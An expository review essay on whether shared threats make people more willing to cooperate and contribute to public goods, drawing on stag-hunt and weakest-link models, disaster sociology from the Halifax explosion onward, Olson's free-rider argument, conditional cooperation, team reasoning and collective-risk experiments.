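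In *Dying to cooperate*, Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021) tested the effect of adversity by having 132 British students play an online stag hunt in which a character slowly used up its energy and starved if it ran out. Players could switch between hares and stags at any time. The lower a player's energy, the more likely a switch was to be towards the stag. According to the fitted line for the harsher settings, 91% of switches by a player with no energy left would be towards the stag, compared with 68% in the milder settings. For a player with half their energy left, the figures were 51% and 48%.

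Hunger may have made players more cooperative, but a greater willingness to take risks would explain the result nearly as well. The instructions described the hare as a certain 100 calories and the stag as a 50% chance of 200, so a player close to starving may have chosen the stag because it was a gamble with a big prize. Ibbotson and colleagues note that many hungry animals take more risks, including sparrows and salmon that have no partner to rely on.

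### Helping as a warning

People sometimes take risks to defend their neighbours. In *Reputation and Cooperation in Defense*, Hugh-Jones and Zultan (2012) start from the August 2011 riots in English cities, when people formed vigilante groups even though the rioters had not threatened them personally. They argue that a selfish person can gain by helping to defend others because attackers watch how a group reacts.

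In their model, an attacker strikes one random member of a group, and another random member can give something up to help the victim. Members of a few groups have strong ties and always help, while the rest are selfish. The attacker cannot tell which kind of group it is facing, but it can move to another one without losing anything. It leaves in search of easier victims if someone helps, and stays if nobody does, because it then knows that the group is selfish.

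The value of driving the attacker away depends on the size of the group and on how much its members care about the future. Suppose a group has 100 members, and each counts every attack as 99% as important as the one before. Future attacks then add up to the equivalent of 99 present ones. Each has a one in 100 chance of falling on the helper, so she should be willing to give up almost as much to help a stranger as to avoid an attack on herself. In a group of 1,000, she should be willing to give up only about a tenth as much. The result holds even if only a tiny share of groups have strong ties, and even if the helper loses more than the victim gains.

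The group's reputation is itself a weakest-link good. A single refusal to help shows the attacker that the group doesn't cooperate, so the attacker stays and nobody has any reason to help again. Hugh-Jones and Zultan therefore predict that threats make people both more helpful and more sensitive to what others do. That prediction could help researchers distinguish this explanation from a simple rise in sympathy within the group.

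In an extension of the model, the attacker watches how a group behaves in everyday life before deciding whether to attack. Selfish members may then cooperate on things unrelated to defence to look united. If too many selfish groups do this, looking united no longer deters attackers. There is also always an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no one can gain by changing only their own part, in which selfish groups don't cooperate to look united.

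The argument fits the vigilantes of 2011 better than the hundreds of volunteers who swept the streets afterwards, since sweeping was unlikely to deter rioters. It also cannot explain why people help against a flood, which cannot be deterred. Hugh-Jones and Zultan accept that deliberate self-interest does not easily explain some reactions to attack. In Israel, for example, judges in small-claims courts favoured people of their own nationality more after terrorist attacks nearby. They suggest that a tendency to close ranks evolved in small groups that did need to deter attackers, and that people still act on it in situations where it no longer benefits them.

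### Is each person really pivotal?

All these arguments work only if a person's own contribution noticeably affects her own safety. This is true in Anarchia, because nobody else can build on Andy's land. In a real city, if a volunteer stays at home, the organisers can put someone else in her place on the sandbag line. A dike may fail at its lowest point, but because volunteers can replace one another, each of them faces a game closer to the sum rule.

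Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that even on the island, an owner who distrusts a neighbour can build a dike round his own land. On a square island with sides of 1 kilometre, split equally between two owners, each has 2 kilometres of coast and needs 3 kilometres of dike to enclose his half. If both do this and share the wall down the middle, they build 5 kilometres in total, compared with 4 for a joint dike round the coast. The joint dike saves them money, but neither needs the other's help to be protected. Hirshleifer's prediction that everyone will contribute is therefore strongest when protecting oneself alone is very expensive, as the village-dam experiment by Gross and colleagues also suggests.

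Neighbours who face the same threat may not want the same thing. The 2012 blog post describes a valley in which each landowner can clear debris from a stream. A blockage floods the land above it and spares the land below. If Andy, at the top, leaves his stretch blocked, heavy rain floods only him. Babs, Carl and Dawn stay dry and have no reason to clear their own stretches. If Babs has also left hers blocked, Andy cannot save himself by clearing his.

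A siege probably comes closest to the stag hunt, since the besiegers look for the worst-guarded part of the wall. A city can fall because a lone sentry falls asleep at a gate, but not because one of a thousand soldiers does so on a well-manned wall, where a commander can also move troops to cover for him. It would be more realistic to apply the weakest-link rule to the units that hold each section and the sum rule to the soldiers within them.

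De Jaegher and Hoyer also mention epidemics, in which one unvaccinated person may infect a whole population. That can happen when a disease has almost disappeared or has just arrived. In the middle of an epidemic, one more refusal rarely affects anyone but the refuser and the people close to her. If each case would infect four others in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once about three-quarters are immune, so the public good does not require everyone to contribute. A vaccine that protects the person who takes it is also partly a private good, and many people will want it for that reason alone.

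De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, examined how the chance of being pivotal depends on the number of people a group needs. In a group of seven that needs everyone, a member who is sure of the other six is certain to be pivotal. If the group needs six, her chance is at most about 40%, and if it needs four, at most 31%. If it needs only one, she is pivotal whenever nobody else acts. In large groups that need about half their members, the maximum falls towards zero. A worse threat may therefore make cooperation possible if it raises the number needed from four to seven, but may end it if the number rises from one to four.

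People often don't know how many contributions they need. A flood forecast may be off by a foot, so a dike that seems high enough may turn out to be too low. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, a study of public goods with uncertain thresholds, cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which uncertainty about the threshold made success much less likely. Later experiments on the collective-risk game examine how the size of the risk affects giving. In this game, a group that misses a funding target probably loses its remaining money.

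### When nobody goes first

Even if everyone's contribution is essential, a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The islanders may all be terrified of the sea and still fail to contribute because each expects a neighbour not to.

Hirshleifer did not expect this to happen. In a later textbook that Brooks quotes, he and a co-author use a game in which two people each receive 2 if both pay 1, and nothing otherwise. They call it "sensible" for both to pay, since players in the same position will probably make the same choice and would both prefer the better outcome. But a player who pays alone loses 1, so she should keep her money if she thinks her partner is less than 50% likely to pay. The textbook's argument gives her no reason to expect her partner to pay if she doubts that her partner has followed it. A higher threat does help. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's game against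 an enemy, raising the value from 10 to 14 lowers the confidence each neighbour needs from 60% to 43%.

Communication can help more. Ibbotson and colleagues ran computer simulations in which each hunter always went after stags or always went after hares. When hunters could not ask about each other's plans, the hare hunters did better in mild conditions, because stag hunters wasted time on partners who would never help them. The stag hunters came out ahead only in harsher conditions, where a hare no longer provided enough energy to live on. When hunters could ask before setting off, the stag hunters did at least as well as the hare hunters in almost every setting, and they survived in conditions that killed everyone when hunters could not ask. The simulated hunters always answered truthfully. Real neighbours may not, but visible work, such as a half-built dike on the next plot, is harder to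 fake than a promise.

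## The view that shared danger makes people more willing to help

Hirshleifer's islanders build dikes to keep their own land dry. Sociologists who study disasters began by studying people who had much less to gain from helping, such as café owners who gave away lunches after an explosion. Many of these sociologists concluded that people who face danger together come to care more about one another, or feel that they owe help they would not owe on an ordinary day.

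### The City of Comrades

On 6 December 1917 the munitions ship Mont Blanc blew up in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, and left thousands of people without food, clothing or shelter. In *Catastrophe and Social Change*, Prince (1920) described how the city coped. According to *The Place of the 1917 Explosion in Halifax Harbor*, a paper from the Disaster Research Center in Delaware, this was the first systematic social-scientific study of any disaster.

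After the Halifax explosion, drugstores gave away supplies, and the Grocers' Guild sold its stock to the relief committee at cost and delivered it free. A soldier who had lost an eye in the blast worked all day. People called Halifax the City of Comrades. Outsiders sent about $8 million in fifteen weeks. In Boston, so many people rushed to put gifts aboard a relief ship that the police had to call out their reserves.

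Not all of Prince's details suggest that danger had made people kinder. Many of the earliest rescuers were visitors with no family in the city, because residents ran home first to look for their own relatives. He also thought that a disaster brings out what is already in a person. Once some households had taken in the homeless, it became "the thing to do" for anyone with a spare room, which sounds more like the social pressure that DellaVigna and colleagues described in door-to-door fundraising in Chicago.

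In *Disasters and Mental Health*, written in 1961 and published in 1996, the American sociologist Charles Fritz asked why large disasters leave survivors in such good mental health. He argued that openly sharing danger and loss turns them into a "community of sufferers" and ends their usual isolation. Allen Barton, in *Communities in Disaster* (1969), wrote of a "therapeutic community" and tried to work out when one forms.

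Dynes and Quarantelli (1975), in *Community Conflict*, point out that Fritz and Barton had to rely mostly on other people's reports of a few disasters. Dynes and Quarantelli drew on their own centre's field studies of more than 100 disasters. They found that open conflict was rare during the emergency itself and more common afterwards, though some towns on the Mississippi coast were quarrelling very soon after Hurricane Camille.

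### Why danger might draw people together

In *Catastrophe Compassion*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki (2020) gives the pattern that name and argues that people help members of their own groups, and that a disaster can create a group in seconds. When a bomb goes off on a bus, for example, passengers who were strangers may feel that they will live or die together. Someone who ignores a charity collector outside a supermarket may help the same man in a flood because she now thinks of him as one of "us".

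A disaster also makes need easy to see. Dynes and Quarantelli note that people in an emergency agree on what matters most, beginning with saving lives, and that helpers can see the results of their own work. The doubts people use as excuses for not giving to charity are harder to sustain beside a collapsed house. People may also find it easier to talk about their suffering when everyone is suffering openly. Zaki cites a study of Spaniards after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, in which those who talked more about the attack in the first week reported more solidarity and less loneliness seven weeks later, though they may simply have had more friends to begin with.

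Danger can also suspend differences of rank. In the Halifax shelters, men, women and children of every sort slept side by side in what Prince calls a "fellowship of suffering". But people soon asked for different seats at the dining tables, and Catholics and Protestants asked to move to shelters of their own religion.

Stress itself may make people seek company. In 2000 the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed that people under stress care for the young and turn to others, a response they called "tend and befriend" and thought was stronger in women. The experiment in which the threat of electric shocks reduced free-riding fits this idea. But stress might instead increase helping by making it feel less burdensome. Prince thought that excitement hid relief workers' fatigue, since they began to collapse only on the fifth day. He also reported that many seemed "curiously detached"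 from the suffering around them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they worked because they felt more for the victims.

Solidarity may also solve a problem of trust. Dynes and Quarantelli draw on the sociologist Turner's argument that people who take on emergency work have to neglect other essential tasks and rely on others to do them. A nurse can go to the hospital only if she believes a neighbour will look after her children. Visible acts of kindness give her a reason to believe it, much as an islander is reassured by seeing a half-built dike on the next plot.

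### Altruism or alliance?

Economists took up the subject in 1967 because people seemed to ignore the market after disasters. Kunreuther (1967), in *The peculiar economics of disaster*, observed that landlords and shopkeepers hesitated to raise prices and sometimes cut them, though a loss of housing would normally push rents up. Residents did not hoard food when asked not to, and people who had lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives, which kept down the demand for housing. He concluded that disasters briefly change residents' utility functions, which describe what people want.

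Many economists distrust this kind of explanation, because anyone can explain any behaviour after the fact by saying that people's wants changed. De Alessi (1967), in *A utility analysis of post-disaster co-operation*, and Christopher Douty in 1972 used standard theory to try to explain why people help after disasters. In their account, people always care somewhat about others, and a disaster changes only their circumstances.

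Suppose a woman has $40,000 a year to spend and her neighbour has $30,000. She cares about his spending a quarter as much as about her own, and a given percentage change in spending matters equally at any income. She then does best to give him money only if he has less than a quarter of what she has, and to stop once he has a quarter of what she has left. In an ordinary year she gives nothing. If a flood spares her but leaves him with $2,000, she gives $6,400, although she cares about him as much as before.

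The same sums can reveal a real change in how much she cares about him. If the flood halves both incomes, he still has three-quarters as much as she does, and she gives nothing. If it halves hers and leaves him with $2,000, she gives $2,400. A gift of $6,400 instead would mean that she now cared about him roughly two and a half times as much as before. Standard theory therefore predicts that people spared by a disaster will help those it ruined, whereas an increase in giving among people who have all lost heavily would support Kunreuther.

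Very slight concern for others is enough to explain why people filled sandbags in Fargo. In the earlier example, a volunteer's day of work cost her $150 and brought $20 to her own household and $160,000 to the town. If she values a dollar to a neighbour at a tenth of a cent, the day is worth about $180 to her, so she goes. She wouldn't give $150 to a charity that brought its recipients $150 of benefit, because that benefit would be worth only 15 cents to her. Her reason to volunteer is no weaker in a larger town. A town twice as large needs twice as many bags, so she does half as large a share of the work but helps protect twice as many houses. This assumes, as before, that every bag counts equally, and also that nobody else would have filled hers.

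Jack Hirshleifer suggested a third explanation in "Disaster Behaviour: Altruism or Alliance?", an essay in his *Economic Behaviour in Adversity* (1988). He saw a community as an alliance that its members depend on for their safety and livelihood. One member's selfishness hardly threatens the alliance in normal times, but after a disaster it may collapse unless members do their part, as his weakest-link rule implies. A shopkeeper who holds prices down may therefore be protecting the town he needs for his living.

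The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Residents' preferences change | Preferences stay the same, needs change | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Help stays mainly among those who went through the disaster | Spared outsiders give, and victims get help wherever they live | Outsiders give and get little, unless members need them |
| Duration | Until the feeling fades, even if need remains | Until victims recover or someone else pays | Until the community is out of danger |
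| People who cannot help in return | They get help, because they suffer most | They get help if they are worst off | They get less, unless abandoning them would frighten the rest |

The alliance explanation does not easily account for the Boston crowd, since Boston did not depend on Halifax, or for the visitors who led the early rescue work. Care for the badly injured is weaker evidence against it, because healthy people may stay loyal to a town only if they can expect the same care if they are injured later.

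Conflict returns once the emergency is over, which is consistent with both a temporary change in preferences and an alliance that is no longer in danger. Need alone is a weaker explanation, since many victims are still poor when the quarrels begin. But defenders of standard theory can answer that outside aid has usually arrived by then, which gives neighbours less reason to help.

### Where solidarity stops

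Some theories of evolution suggest that people who help their own group under threat will be less kind to outsiders, a combination that biologists and economists call parochial altruism. In computer simulations published in 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles showed how it could have arisen. A person who risks his life for the group leaves fewer children, on average, than a selfish neighbour, so selfishness should spread within each group. But groups with many people willing to take that risk win wars and take over the losers' land. Willingness to fight for the group and hostility to outsiders could therefore spread together, although neither would have survived alone.

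Laboratory games partly support this view. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, two groups of three play against each other, and a contribution helps the giver's own group and harms the other. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, cite an experiment in which players contributed 54.7% of the time in this game, compared with 27.2% in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs within the group.

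Weisel and Zultan then changed only the instructions, keeping the money at stake the same. One version compared the two groups' total contributions, which presented the other group as a threat to the whole team. The other explained how each opponent's contribution reduced the player's own earnings. Among players with a helpful disposition, conflict raised contributions from 33% to 55% under the group wording, though the effect across all players was small. Under the individual wording, conflict cut their contributions from 61% to 31%, though part of that fall reflects an unusually high starting point. Danger therefore made players more willing to help when they saw it as a threat to their group, but less willing when they saw it as a threat to themselves individually.

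In a related experiment, some groups could chat before they played. Groups that talked about helping their own members contributed more, while talk of harming the other group made no difference. People may therefore help only their own group because they care about its members, without wanting to hurt outsiders.

Floods and earthquakes are a problem for the evolutionary argument because no rival group causes them. Dynes and Quarantelli noticed that victims often talk about a disaster as if it were a human attacker, which may be why people react to disasters much as they do to attacks. They also found that victims could be hostile to outsiders, even those who came to help. Victims tended to accept Salvation Army workers, who seemed to share their feelings, and to resent the more businesslike Red Cross staff.

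Whom people help depends on whom they count as their own. In an experiment on giving to victims of Hurricane Katrina, Fong and Luttmer (2009) asked a broad sample of American adults to divide $100 between themselves and the victims. On average, the victims' race did not affect giving. But people who felt close to their own racial or ethnic group gave substantially more to victims of the same race, while people who did not feel close to their group gave substantially less to same-race victims.

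A shared enemy does not always unite a city. In *A Schicksalsgemeinschaft?* (2001; the German word means "community of fate"), the historian Neil Gregor studied Nuremberg under Allied bombing between 1942 and 1945. He argues that Nazi propagandists invented the story of a people united by the raids, and that the bombing brought out existing tensions and broke up community ties. The survivors Fritz and Prince studied had usually been through a single event, and help was on its way to Halifax within hours, whereas the raids on Nuremberg went on for years and quickly overwhelmed the local authorities. An account by the sociologist Peter Baehr, described in Matthewman and Uekusa's *Theorizing disaster communitas* (2021), could explain the difference. Baehr thinks that communities united by danger rest on fear rather than love, and that they need enough resources to deal with the danger.

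### A duty to rescue

Danger may also change what people think they owe. Many people would say it is terrible to walk past a drowning child but merely ungenerous to ignore a famine appeal. If so, a person can refuse to give to charity and still fill sandbags during a flood without changing her values, because she regards only helping with the flood as a duty.

Survey evidence loosely fits this view. For *Loss Not Need* (1980), Leitko, Rudy and Peterson interviewed 387 residents of a county in western New York. Sixty per cent called relief for disaster victims a very important community service, but only 34% said the same of relief for the poor. The researchers point out that people see a natural disaster as an act of God and often see poverty as the fault of the poor. They also suggest that victims regard disaster relief as putting right an injustice rather than as a gift. But when the researchers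 asked how to divide the relief, 55% of respondents wanted most of it to go to those in greatest need, and only 14% to those who had lost the most. The county was prone to flooding, so some respondents may have been thinking of help they would one day want.

There are reasonable arguments for treating rescue as a duty and charity as a choice. A person on the spot may be the only one who can help. Emergencies are rare, so a duty to help in them leaves people free to lead their own lives, whereas a duty to relieve all poverty would never end. Because anyone might need rescuing, everyone could agree in advance to a rule that bystanders must help when they can do so with little risk or effort.

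The philosopher Peter Singer rejected the distinction between duty and charity in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), which he wrote during the refugee crisis in East Bengal. He argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. In his view, this is why we must wade in to save a drowning child even if it ruins our clothes. He held that neither distance nor the presence of others who could help but don't changes this obligation, so giving to famine relief is also a duty.

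Much of the disagreement is about whether past sacrifices reduce the duty to help again. Suppose that someone who earns $40,000 a year passes a drowning child every week, and that each rescue ruins $100 worth of clothes. After eight rescues she has lost $800, or 2% of her income, roughly the share that Americans give to charity. Few people would say that she may let the ninth child drown. Singer's critics can reply that a rule costing her $5,200 a year, and more if there were more ponds, is no longer the modest rule that everyone would accept in advance. He would answer that the expense does not remove the duty, so long as what she gives up matters much less than a life.

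What people believe matters more for predicting their behaviour than whether they are right. Duty might also affect some donors differently from others. A resident of a threatened town may feel that she owes her neighbours a fair share of work that protects her too. An outside donor owes no such share and can be moved only by the wish to rescue people in danger.

### What would count against this view

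On this view, a reluctant donor gives in a crisis because she has come to identify with the victims, or because she now thinks of giving as joining a rescue rather than answering a charity appeal. Either way, we would expect her to help even when her effort barely affects her own safety, when the people she helps can never repay her, or when nobody is watching.

The view would be weaker if people in danger helped only with work that protected their own property, or if they stopped being generous once they had an easy way out. In the village-dam experiment by Gross and colleagues, cheap private protection did end cooperation in the equal groups. But those players were strangers with modest sums at stake, and buying private protection did the others no harm if they bought it too. Watching who stays when leaving is easy would be more revealing. The people who stayed to defend Fargo may have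 cared more about the town than those who left, but many also had houses there to save.

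## The view that free-riding survives even a total threat

Someone can love her town and fear a flood, yet still suspect that the town will flood or stay dry whether or not she helps. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on that suspicion. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is and how to pursue it, unless someone forces them to or offers each of them a separate reward for joining in.

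Olson drew his main evidence from the state. He wrote that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though its citizens often share a language, a history and a fierce patriotism, and all of them would suffer without courts, police and an army. In a later article, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, he argued that a small band of hunter-gatherers can agree to keep the peace but a large population cannot, even though violence threatens everyone in it.

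The sceptic's case rests mainly on arithmetic, because this evidence is weaker than it looks. A government that can tax has little reason to find out how much people would give, and people who have already paid tax have less reason to give more.

### One gift among ten million

Suppose a disaster is certain to cost ten million people $100,000 each, a trillion dollars in all, unless they pay for enough defences. Nobody knows how much is needed, but it is equally likely to be any sum up to $10 billion, so each $1 billion raised cuts the risk by 10 percentage points. If everyone gave $1,000, they would all be safe, and each would have spent 1% of what they stood to lose.

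Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give $100. Her gift makes a difference only if the total needed falls within the $100 she adds. Since $10 billion contains 100 million such $100 amounts, her gift cuts the risk by one in 100 million. That reduction is worth $10,000 to the group and a tenth of a cent to her.

If the disaster would kill her, and she values her life at $10 million, the gift is worth ten cents to her. She would have to value her life at $10 billion to break even. Because she can't lose more than everything she has, even a total threat gives her only a limited selfish reason to give, and in a group of ten million that reason is far too weak to justify the gift.

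In a small community, a gift can pay for itself, as in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model of a storm. If full protection costs $1,000 per person, a $100 gift pays for itself in a village of fewer than 100 people when each has $100,000 at stake. When each person's life is at stake and valued at $10 million, it pays for itself in a town of up to 10,000.

A few people in a large group may also have far more to lose than the rest. Someone who owned $20 billion of property in the danger zone would gain $2 for every dollar he gave, so he would pay for the whole defence himself if nobody else did. Olson noticed that in small groups the members with the most at stake tend to pay for the others. The sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in reply that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, which also makes them more likely to include such an owner.

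People often answer the sceptic that if one person holds back, everyone else will too. Olson thought this was wrong in a large group, because nobody notices one missing contribution. He gave the example of farmers, who would all gain if they all grew less and so raised the price. But no farmer cuts his harvest out of fear that if he doesn't, the others won't either.

### Would an unselfish person give?

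Olson thought his conclusion held for unselfish people too. A farmer who put other farmers first would still not cut his harvest, because his sacrifice would bring no noticeable benefit to anyone. He wrote that a man who tried to hold back a flood with a pail would probably seem "more of a crank than a saint".

This part of the argument treats an effect too small to notice as no effect. As with the volunteer in Fargo, a slight concern for others can be enough to make giving worthwhile. If the woman weighs other people's losses at 1% of her own, the $10,000 benefit to the group is worth $100 to her and she breaks even. If lives are at stake, the gift is worth $1 million to the group, and she breaks even if she weighs a stranger's life at one ten-thousandth of her own. In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made the same case for voting. A single vote is less likely to decide an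 election in a larger country, but if it does, it affects more people.

The arithmetic is sound, but it describes real people only if they value a benefit spread thinly over millions as highly as the same total benefit to one person. Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, had 120 people divide tokens between themselves and groups of one to nine others. For the average participant, doubling the number of people who each received a given amount made the gift only about 60% more valuable. Nobody knows whether that pattern holds for ten million people, but if it did, giving each of them a tenth of a cent would feel like giving one person $58. At a weight of 1%, the woman would then value the effect of her $100 at 58 cents.

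Other experiments suggest that people may barely notice a group's size once it passes a handful. In *One, Two, Many*, by Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017), people could provide something for themselves or one other person at a cost to a group of payers. An early version of the study, by Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013), reports that people held back more when the number of payers rose from one to three, but not when it rose from three to six or from six to forty. Goethe University Frankfurt's *One, two, many* (2016) reports that up to two-thirds of people are insensitive to group size in this way. The parallel is loose because these people were imposing costs rather than sharing out benefits, but anyone who weighs ten million people like three has almost no reason to give.

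Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021), in *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, tested gifts directly in an online experiment with 1,600 people. "Rich" players started with $3.50 and "poor" ones with 10 cents, and a rich player could spend about a dollar to have a dollar split among the poor players. In groups of four, 33% gave, but in groups of 200, where each poor player would get one cent, only 15% did. When the whole dollar went to one poor player, described in the instructions as the giver's partner, about half gave in both group sizes. An appeal that pairs each donor with one threatened family may therefore raise more than one that describes the danger to millions, even if the money has the same effect.

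The altruist also has a reason to free-ride. If she cares only about whether the defences get built and expects others to raise the $10 billion, she should keep her money. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if all donors thought like this, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero as the population grew. Since most people do give, most donors must also have some other motive, such as the warm glow of giving, which need not grow with the danger.

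Even where the altruist's argument works, it applies equally to any charity that turns $100 into $10,000 of benefit for strangers. If the disaster would kill its victims, the defences cost $1,000 for each life saved, so she would have as much reason to give to a health charity that saved lives at that price. The defence fund can use $10 billion at that rate, while a small charity might run out of useful work. Someone who turns down such a charity should turn down the defence fund too, unless she cares more about the people who share her danger than about the charity's recipients.

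### If the others give

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to, and roughly as much, without working out what their gift will achieve. Researchers identify them by asking each player in a public goods game how much she would give for each possible average gift by the others. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined data from 17 such experiments with more than 7,000 people and found that this was the most common pattern. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports their figures as 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free-riders.

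Free-riders discourage conditional cooperators, though the size of the group need not. Suppose four-fifths of a group match the previous round's average gift and the rest give nothing. The average then falls by a fifth each round, so a group that starts by giving 39% of its money gives about 5% by the tenth round.

Something close to this happened in the largest test of Olson's theory. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, linked four German university laboratories so that up to 100 students could play together for ten rounds. Each student had €1.20 a round, and every euro put in the pot paid each member either 2 or 4 cents. In groups of 100, students gave an average of 13% of their money at the lower return and 23% at the higher one. In groups of eight, where a euro paid each member 25 cents, they gave 27%. Weimann and colleagues concluded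 that Olson was wrong about large groups, since he would have expected them to give almost nothing.

But giving in the groups of 100 with the higher return fell from 39% at the start to 8% at the end. Groups of 100 with the 2-cent return gave half as much as groups of eight with the 25-cent return, although a euro was worth €2 to the whole group in both. Even a 2-cent return is much higher than the return in the ten-million example, in which a woman whose life is at stake gets back only a tenth of a cent for each dollar.

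Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, found that giving does not inevitably decline. They had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds in groups of five. Some groups settled into high giving and others into low giving, and few changed course afterwards. When about 60% of the players gave more than the average in the first few rounds, the group was very likely to end with high giving. Each player's gift tracked what the others had given in the previous round almost one for one. Players with more friends in the village gave more, but richer households gave no more than poorer ones after accounting for friendships.

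If people are mainly conditional cooperators, who contribute when they see others contribute, then members of a threatened group can become more willing to help after seeing neighbours carry sandbags, or less willing after seeing a line of cars leave town. The size of the danger would then matter less than what people see one another do in the first few hours.

Papamichalis and colleagues cite a finding that gives this view some support: higher stakes alone do not on average increase cooperation. But raising the stakes in a laboratory game usually makes a gift cost more as well as achieve more. A worse threat makes the same gift achieve more. That is closer to what Weimann and colleagues did when they doubled the return, which raised giving by about 70% in the groups of 100.

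### What should we do?

Some theorists think the sceptic asks the wrong question. Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that decision theory almost always assumes that each person acts alone on her own preferences, even if those preferences are kind. In team reasoning, a person who sees herself as part of a group asks "What should we do?", works out the best plan for the group, and does her part. The economist Robert Sugden and the game theorist Michael Bacharach developed the best-known versions of this theory.

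*Team Reasoning* illustrates the idea with a game. Two people each choose "high" or "low" without talking. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. High seems the obvious choice, but standard game theory implies only that each should choose high if she expects the other to. A team reasoner sees that both choosing high is best for the pair, so she chooses high. Colman and Gold (2017) think the same reasoning explains why people cooperate in games where each person would gain by free-riding.

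The best plan for the ten million is for everyone to give $1,000. The versions of team reasoning differ on what to do when some people don't reason as a team. Suppose only one person in ten does. If those million people each give $1,000, they raise $1 billion and cut the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 to each of them. Bacharach's team reasoners take into account that some people won't join in, and they would still give in this case. Sugden's do their part only if they have reason to think the others will do theirs, so they might not give.

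The economist John Roemer has proposed a related way of thinking, which he calls Kantian. Each person asks whether she would like everyone's contribution to rise in the same proportion as her own. If everyone is giving $100, doubling all gifts would cost her another $100 and would be worth $10,000 to her. She would therefore want gifts to keep rising until everyone gave $1,000. She does not have to be generous or believe that anyone will copy her.

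This gives people a reason to contribute against a common threat that the altruist's argument does not give them. A selfish person who reasons in Roemer's way would help build the dike, because she gains if everyone does. She would not give to a homeless shelter she never expects to need, because if everyone like her gave more, she would pay more and get nothing back. Team reasoning leads to the same result if danger makes people think of the town as "we" and an ordinary charity appeal does not.

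Olson's evidence suggests that neither idea describes most people. Everyone gains from courts and roads, so people who reasoned in either way would offer to pay for them without being taxed. Trade unions are a better test than the state, because they began without any power to tax. All the workers in an industry gain from higher wages, but Olson argued that the large national unions survived mainly because workers had to join. In New York, carters seem to have shut non-members out of the trade as early as 1667. Perhaps few people reason as a team, or perhaps people do so only when a threat is as obvious as a rising river.

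### Three other explanations for a surge

Sceptics accept that contributions sometimes rise sharply in times of danger, but they offer three explanations for how this can happen even if nobody has become more willing to give.

One reason giving may rise in a crisis is that more people notice the appeal. Suppose that in an ordinary month 10% of households notice an appeal and 5% of those give, so one household in 200 gives. If a disaster fills the news and 60% notice the appeal, with 5% of those still giving, three households in 100 will give. That is six times as many, although each household is as willing as before. To measure willingness, it is therefore more useful to look at the share who give among those who saw the appeal. A charity could estimate this share by sending the same letter to randomly chosen households before and during a crisis. Comparing equally deadly disasters that got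 very different amounts of coverage would also help.

People may also move their giving instead of adding to it. A household that gives $600 a year might send $200 to a flood appeal and cut its other gifts to $400. The flood charity receives more, but the household has given no more than usual. To detect this, researchers need records of the household's gifts to every cause over several years, since the $200 may come out of next year's giving. Volunteers can move their time in the same way, by filling sandbags on the Saturday they usually spend at the food bank. Giving also tends to rise with share prices, so researchers should compare the household with similar ones that the disaster did not touch or that never saw the appeal.

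The last explanation is compulsion or social pressure. Olson used the term "selective incentives" for rewards that go only to contributors and punishments that fall only on non-contributors, such as a neighbour's contempt or a fine for dodging a tax. He thought that social pressure works mainly where people know each other, and that a large organisation can use it only if it is made up of small local branches. Propaganda might create similar pressure across a whole country, but somebody has to pay for it first. A simple test would be to ask some households to give in a sealed envelope and others on a list that their neighbours can read, and to see whether the surge appears only in the second group.

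Compulsion is harder to interpret, because people may want it. If the ten million held a secret vote on making everyone pay $1,000, even a selfish voter would vote yes, since she would gain $99,000. Mollerstrom and colleagues found a milder version of this. The share who gave fell by more than half in the larger groups, but about half of the players in groups of both sizes voted to make all the rich players pay the poor. A tax or a draft therefore does not prove that people were unwilling to contribute. How they voted on it, how many evaded it and how many volunteered before it began would be better evidence, and wartime records sometimes include all three.

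Olson also counted guilt as a selective incentive, since only people who fail to help feel it. But he left moral motives out of his explanations, partly because nobody can prove what moved a person to act. This was sensible, because a theory that counts guilt as an incentive can explain any surge in giving. Suppose people who receive the same request and give in private give more as the danger grows, without giving less to other causes. A sceptic could say the danger only made them feel guiltier about refusing, but someone who feels guiltier about refusing has become more willing to give.

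## Does a higher risk of loss raise contributions in experiments?

The collective-risk game gives six students a small version of the choice facing the sceptic's ten million people. The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced it in 2008, and researchers have since run dozens of versions, mostly to study climate change. In *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 sources and found that 67 used a threshold game of this kind, more than used any other. Because the experimenter sets the risk of loss, the game can show whether a greater risk by itself makes people give more, which real floods and epidemics cannot.

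### Six players and €120

In an experiment by Milinski and his colleagues, each player in a group of six starts with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others have put in. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they risk losing all of it. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for a further ten. The account pays nothing back to the players, so the only benefit they get from contributing is protection against this loss.

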